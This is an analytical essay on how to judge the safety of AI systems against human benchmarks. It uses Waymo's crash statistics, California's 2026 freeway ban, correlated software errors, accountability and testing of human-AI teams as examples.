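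A vehicle can be safer than the average driver without making the roads safer, and vice versa. Suppose careful drivers cover 95% of miles and have 1 injury crash per million miles, while drunk or reckless drivers cover the other 5% and have 9. The average is then 1.4. An automated car with a rate of 1.2 is 14% safer than the average driver but 20% more dangerous than a careful one. Whether it makes the roads safer depends on whom it replaces. If it mostly takes home people who would have driven drunk, it prevents many crashes, but if it mostly replaces careful drivers, it causes more.

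A car could be safer than any careful driver and still add to crashes by drawing people away from trains and buses. At Waymo's reported crash rates, 100 miles of human driving would have to turn into more than 560 miles of Waymo driving before injury crashes increased, so Waymo is wrong to argue that its service could only increase crashes overall if it raised total traffic by more than 80%. But if a rider would otherwise have taken a train, every mile on the road adds some risk.

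The legal standard also applies to a particular piece of driving, whereas a crash rate describes a whole record. According to the British government's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research*, "careful and competent" is already the benchmark for judging human drivers. Someone who drives through a barrier cannot excuse it in court by pointing to twenty years without a crash, even though that one mistake may barely affect their crash rate.

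Nobody knows how many miles careful drivers cover, so we can't calculate their crash rate. Waymo has instead compared its system with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the road. A study of insurance claims set another demanding standard by comparing Waymo with drivers of recent car models. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the newer cars.

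### Waymo's record on city streets

Waymo publishes a regularly updated comparison of its cars with human drivers. Through June 2026, the cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. They were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. The comparison counts all injury crashes, regardless of who was at fault.

Waymo has an obvious interest in the result. However, its crash counts come from reports that federal regulators require, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the analysis. It built the human baseline in three steps:

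1. It took police-reported crashes and miles driven in the counties where it operates, keeping only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways.
2. It gave more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most, because dense areas tend to have more crashes.
3. It raised the number of human injury crashes to allow for an estimated 32% that never reach the police.

The baseline counts the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. An average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing Waymo's rate with the number of human crashes per mile would make an equally safe fleet look almost twice as dangerous.

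The allowance for unreported crashes makes a modest difference. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction about 74%. Crashes in which an airbag opened needed no such allowance in Waymo's analysis, and those were also 82% lower. The choice of place matters more:

| Area | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human baseline | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
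| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |

Waymo's own rate differs fairly little between cities. The reduction is largest in San Francisco mainly because the human baseline there is so high. A national baseline would be even harder to interpret. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) reports that drivers on surface streets in Memphis are involved in fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston. A car that matched the national average would have about three times the fatal crash rate of drivers in Boston and a third of the rate in Memphis.

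The main comparison doesn't adjust for time of day, which probably works against Waymo. The share of driving done overnight is four times as large for Waymo as for people, and human crash rates between midnight and 4 a.m. are 2 to 6 times the general average. A separate study matched 127 million Waymo miles to human driving by place, day and hour. It found 359 fewer injury crashes, with 53% of the reduction between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. This is a fairer comparison with the drivers Waymo replaces. But late-night crash rates are high partly because of drunk driving, so matching by hour also makes the baseline less like a careful driver.

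An independent study supports the overall result. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), who work for the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving driverless technology and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. In *Rise of the machines*, they report that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer reportable crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024.

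The results for individual cities are less consistent. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, and did not add unreported crashes. Their injury rate for human drivers was 1.27 per million miles, less than a fifth of Waymo's figure for human drivers. They also counted fewer of Waymo's crashes, and found a reduction of 76% instead of 90%. For all reportable crashes, the reduction there was only 35%.

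About half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. That is a real benefit, but it doesn't come from better driving. Empty cars can't explain most of the difference in injuries, because crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by as much as injuries did.

Waymo's cars are very probably safer than the average driver on these streets, and they may well be safer than careful drivers too. If careful drivers cover 90% of human miles, they would have to account for only 16% of the vehicles in injury crashes to be as safe as Waymo, even though reckless drivers also hit them.

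The data provide much less evidence about deaths. At the national average of about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, we would expect only about three over the distance Waymo has driven, and Waymo acknowledges that it cannot yet compare death rates statistically. The reduction in crashes also varies by type. Injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections were 96% lower than the human baseline, but front-to-rear injury crashes were only 48% lower.

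### California's freeway ban

Waymo's 82% figure does not cover freeways, where the company had not driven enough to compare its cars with people. On November 5, 2026, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On November 11, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from freeways, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety".

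ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports that nobody was hurt and no cars collided. But the DMV noted that the construction incident happened despite restrictions and fixes made after similar incidents. Waymo had paused freeway driving in several cities in May to improve how its cars handled construction zones. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo stopped using freeways after the November order in all five areas where it had offered freeway rides. Its cars continued to run on ordinary streets.

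The incidents do not show that Waymo is more dangerous than human drivers on freeways. People drive into construction zones too, and a comparison would need rates for both. In July, GHSA had warned against judging the technology by a single viral video instead of data from millions of miles. The ban may even reduce safety. Riders who switch to human-driven cars lose whatever safety advantage Waymo has, and if Waymo's cars take surface streets, they use roads where human drivers have 2.3 times the fatal crash rate of freeways.

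Still, the DMV had good reasons not to rely on the average. The 82% came from a different kind of road, so using it to defend freeway driving would assume without evidence that it applies there. Even an average for freeways would have left out these incidents, because an injury-crash rate doesn't include a near miss with a construction worker.

An average can also improve while one group becomes less safe. Suppose driverless cars halved freeway injuries overall but hit twice as many construction workers. The workers would face more risk so that others could face less. They could reasonably ask the company to fix the fault first, especially when it can choose where its cars drive. The California case shows why a low average is not enough to accept a system. The average still matters, and the DMV let Waymo keep driving where its record is strong.

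### When every copy makes the same mistake

Cars running identical software are more likely than human drivers to make the same mistake, and that can matter even when their overall error rate is no higher. For example, three cars from the same fleet entered the same closure, although three people might also have followed one another in.

Suppose there are 100 kinds of scan, and 100 hospitals each read one scan of each kind a day. One AI system has a 1% chance of misreading any scan, and its errors are unrelated to each other. Another reads 99 kinds perfectly but always misreads the remaining kind, at every hospital.

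| | Errors are independent | Same error everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among 10,000 scans | About 100 | 100 |
| Chance of an error for a patient with the problem kind of scan | 1% | 100% |
| Chance that a second hospital with the same system repeats an error | 1% | 100% |
| Daily errors if the problem kind becomes ten times as common | About 109 | 1,000 |
| Daily errors after engineers fix the problem kind | About 99 | 0 |

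The two systems are equally accurate, but the second makes all its errors on one kind of scan, so patients with that kind of scan would be much worse off with it. Another opinion from the same system could not help them, and an outbreak that made their condition more common would cause many more errors. A test that left out that kind of scan would also give the second system a perfect score.

The last row contains the best reply. Engineers can correct a shared error in every copy at once, while a hospital has to retrain its doctors one at a time. Repeated errors are also easier to notice. Regulators can act on a whole fleet, which they can't do with human drivers. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes emergency zones that driverless cars must leave and may not enter. Human errors are not independent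 either. For example, radiologists tend to miss the same difficult tumors.

This reply is weaker the longer an error goes unnoticed. A car driving among construction workers is noticed within minutes, but a missed cancer may not come to light for years, while every hospital using the system keeps making the same mistake. The first correction may also fail. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that November's halt to Waymo's freeway rides in California was the second of the year.

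Correcting a system quickly also weakens the evidence for its performance. Waymo's crash rates combine many versions of its software, because a single version has too few miles for a useful comparison. Each update could introduce an error that is absent from the earlier record. A company that updates often therefore needs to test new versions before release as well as monitor them afterwards.

### Who answers for an error?

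An AI system with the same error rate as a human is less acceptable if the people it harms cannot get the explanation and compensation they could get if a human had made the error. A doctor who misses a tumor can lose a license, and a careless driver can go to prison. When an AI misses the tumor, the maker may blame the hospital for using old scanners, the hospital may blame the maker, and both may blame the doctor who was supposed to check the result.

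Responsibility is easier to settle when one company makes the system, runs it and keeps the records. California could restrict all of Waymo's freeway driving by changing one permit, which is simpler than disciplining thousands of drivers. The new UN rules also require vehicles to store data that investigators can use afterwards. It is harder in hospitals, where one company builds the software and other people decide how to use it. The company and the hospital can agree beforehand on who must check the output and who pays for a mistake, but a good score in a reader study does not answer either question.

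### Testing people and AI together

If a person working with AI is better than either alone, comparing the two separately may lead to the wrong choice. Suppose a radiologist and an AI each find 90 of 100 cancers, and 85 of those are found by both. Replacing the radiologist with the AI would not increase the number found, but together they could find 95. To reach 95, the radiologist has to recognize which of the AI's marks are right. If she dismisses two of the five cancers that only the AI found, the total is 93, and she may also accept some of its false alarms.

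Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI researchers should make teams of people and AI systems a main object of evaluation. Researchers usually treat a problem as solved once a system working alone beats people. This encourages developers to build systems that replace people, and gives them much less reason to build ones that ask useful questions, admit uncertainty or help people learn. A more accurate system can even make a team worse if its mistakes are harder for people to predict.

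Kulveit and colleagues suggest starting with real software problems and four groups: people alone, AI alone, people working alongside AI, and people who hand work to AI and return to it later. Researchers would measure how many problems each group solved, and whether people accepted good suggestions and rejected bad ones. They would also test the participants without AI before and after, to see whether using it had made them better or worse at the work.

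The cited evidence on human-AI teams is mixed, so pairing a person with an AI won't necessarily improve results. In one study of appraising medical research, teams were 89% to 96% accurate and did better than people or AI alone. But a review of workplace research found that adding an AI teammate often reduced coordination, communication and trust.

Kulveit and colleagues also answer the objections that team tests cost more and take longer than running a model on a fixed set of questions, that people vary in skill, and that "good collaboration" is partly a matter of opinion. They propose a cheap standalone test for every system, tests with simulated users while developers are improving it, and tests with real people before deployment. To account for differences in skill, they would use larger samples and test the same people with and without AI.

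This is a reasonable answer for a hospital system that will stay in use for years. It is less convincing for general models that developers replace every few months, because few people may still be using the model by the time the results are ready. Testing with simulated users would be faster, but they probably underrepresent fatigue and bias, which are among the main reasons to test a team, so Kulveit and colleagues do not want them to replace real participants.

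Team tests also suit some jobs better than others. A driverless taxi has no driver to assist, and Kulveit and colleagues agree that it needs thorough testing on its own, although remote staff and other road users still affect its safety. If an AI is much better than the people it works with, they may lower its performance by overruling it. Adding a test group in which the AI works alone would reveal this and prevent a company from using a human supervisor to make an unsafe system look acceptable.

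### Acceptance without a human standard

An absolute risk limit sets a maximum rate of harm, regardless of how well people perform. The draft UN rules combined this idea with a human standard. Connected Automated Driving quotes them as requiring a system to be "free from unreasonable safety risk" and to perform at least as well as a competent and careful driver. The first requirement is useful because it covers risks that are unacceptable even if people also pose them. But it doesn't give a number, so someone still has to decide how much risk is unreasonable.

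A numerical limit can be very hard to test. A company's fleet would need to drive about 330 million miles without a death to show, with at most a 2.5% chance of error, that its death rate is below the national average. A limit ten times stricter would require 3.3 billion miles, which would take about 16 years at 4 million miles a week.

Fixed performance goals, like the ones IDx-DR had to meet, are easier to check, and nobody can lower them by recruiting weak human readers. They can also target a known fault. For example, a regulator could require cars to pass 1,000 varied construction closures without entering one, which would rule out a failure rate above about 0.4% in closures like those. California has set a similar condition for letting Waymo back on freeways. Waymo must provide sufficient evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, regardless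 of how well people do it.

A randomized trial of the whole workflow, such as MASAI in breast screening, measures what happens when people use a system in practice. It avoids the laboratory effect and captures how staff ignore, misuse or benefit from the AI. A taxi company could run a similar trial by randomly sending each customer either a driverless car or a human driver. This would match the two groups by place, time and weather without complicated adjustments. It would also compare Waymo with professional drivers, a group for which Waymo says no suitable public data exist. If Waymo's published rates applied, 5 million miles on each side would produce about 19 injury crashes with human drivers and 3 with driverless cars.

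Trials are much worse at detecting rare failures. A trial with 100,000 patients still tests only one AI system. If an unusual event would make every copy fail once in ten years, it probably won't happen during a two-year trial. The maker may also have replaced the tested version by the time the results appear.

Regulators therefore also need evidence from after approval. An account on GlobalAutoRegs of UN meetings describes the draft driving rules as relying more on safety cases and monitoring in use than on pass-or-fail tests. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Waymo uses one to decide when to release its software, and says its comparison with human drivers is not meant to establish what is "safe enough".

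A safety case can cover shared errors, rare disasters and new kinds of road, which may not show up in an average. However, the company seeking approval normally writes the safety case, and a weak argument can be hard to spot in a long document. The UN rules require audits of makers' safety management and continuous reporting once vehicles are in use. Regulators should also state in advance what would make them restrict a system, such as a vehicle entering a construction zone again after its maker reported fixing the problem.
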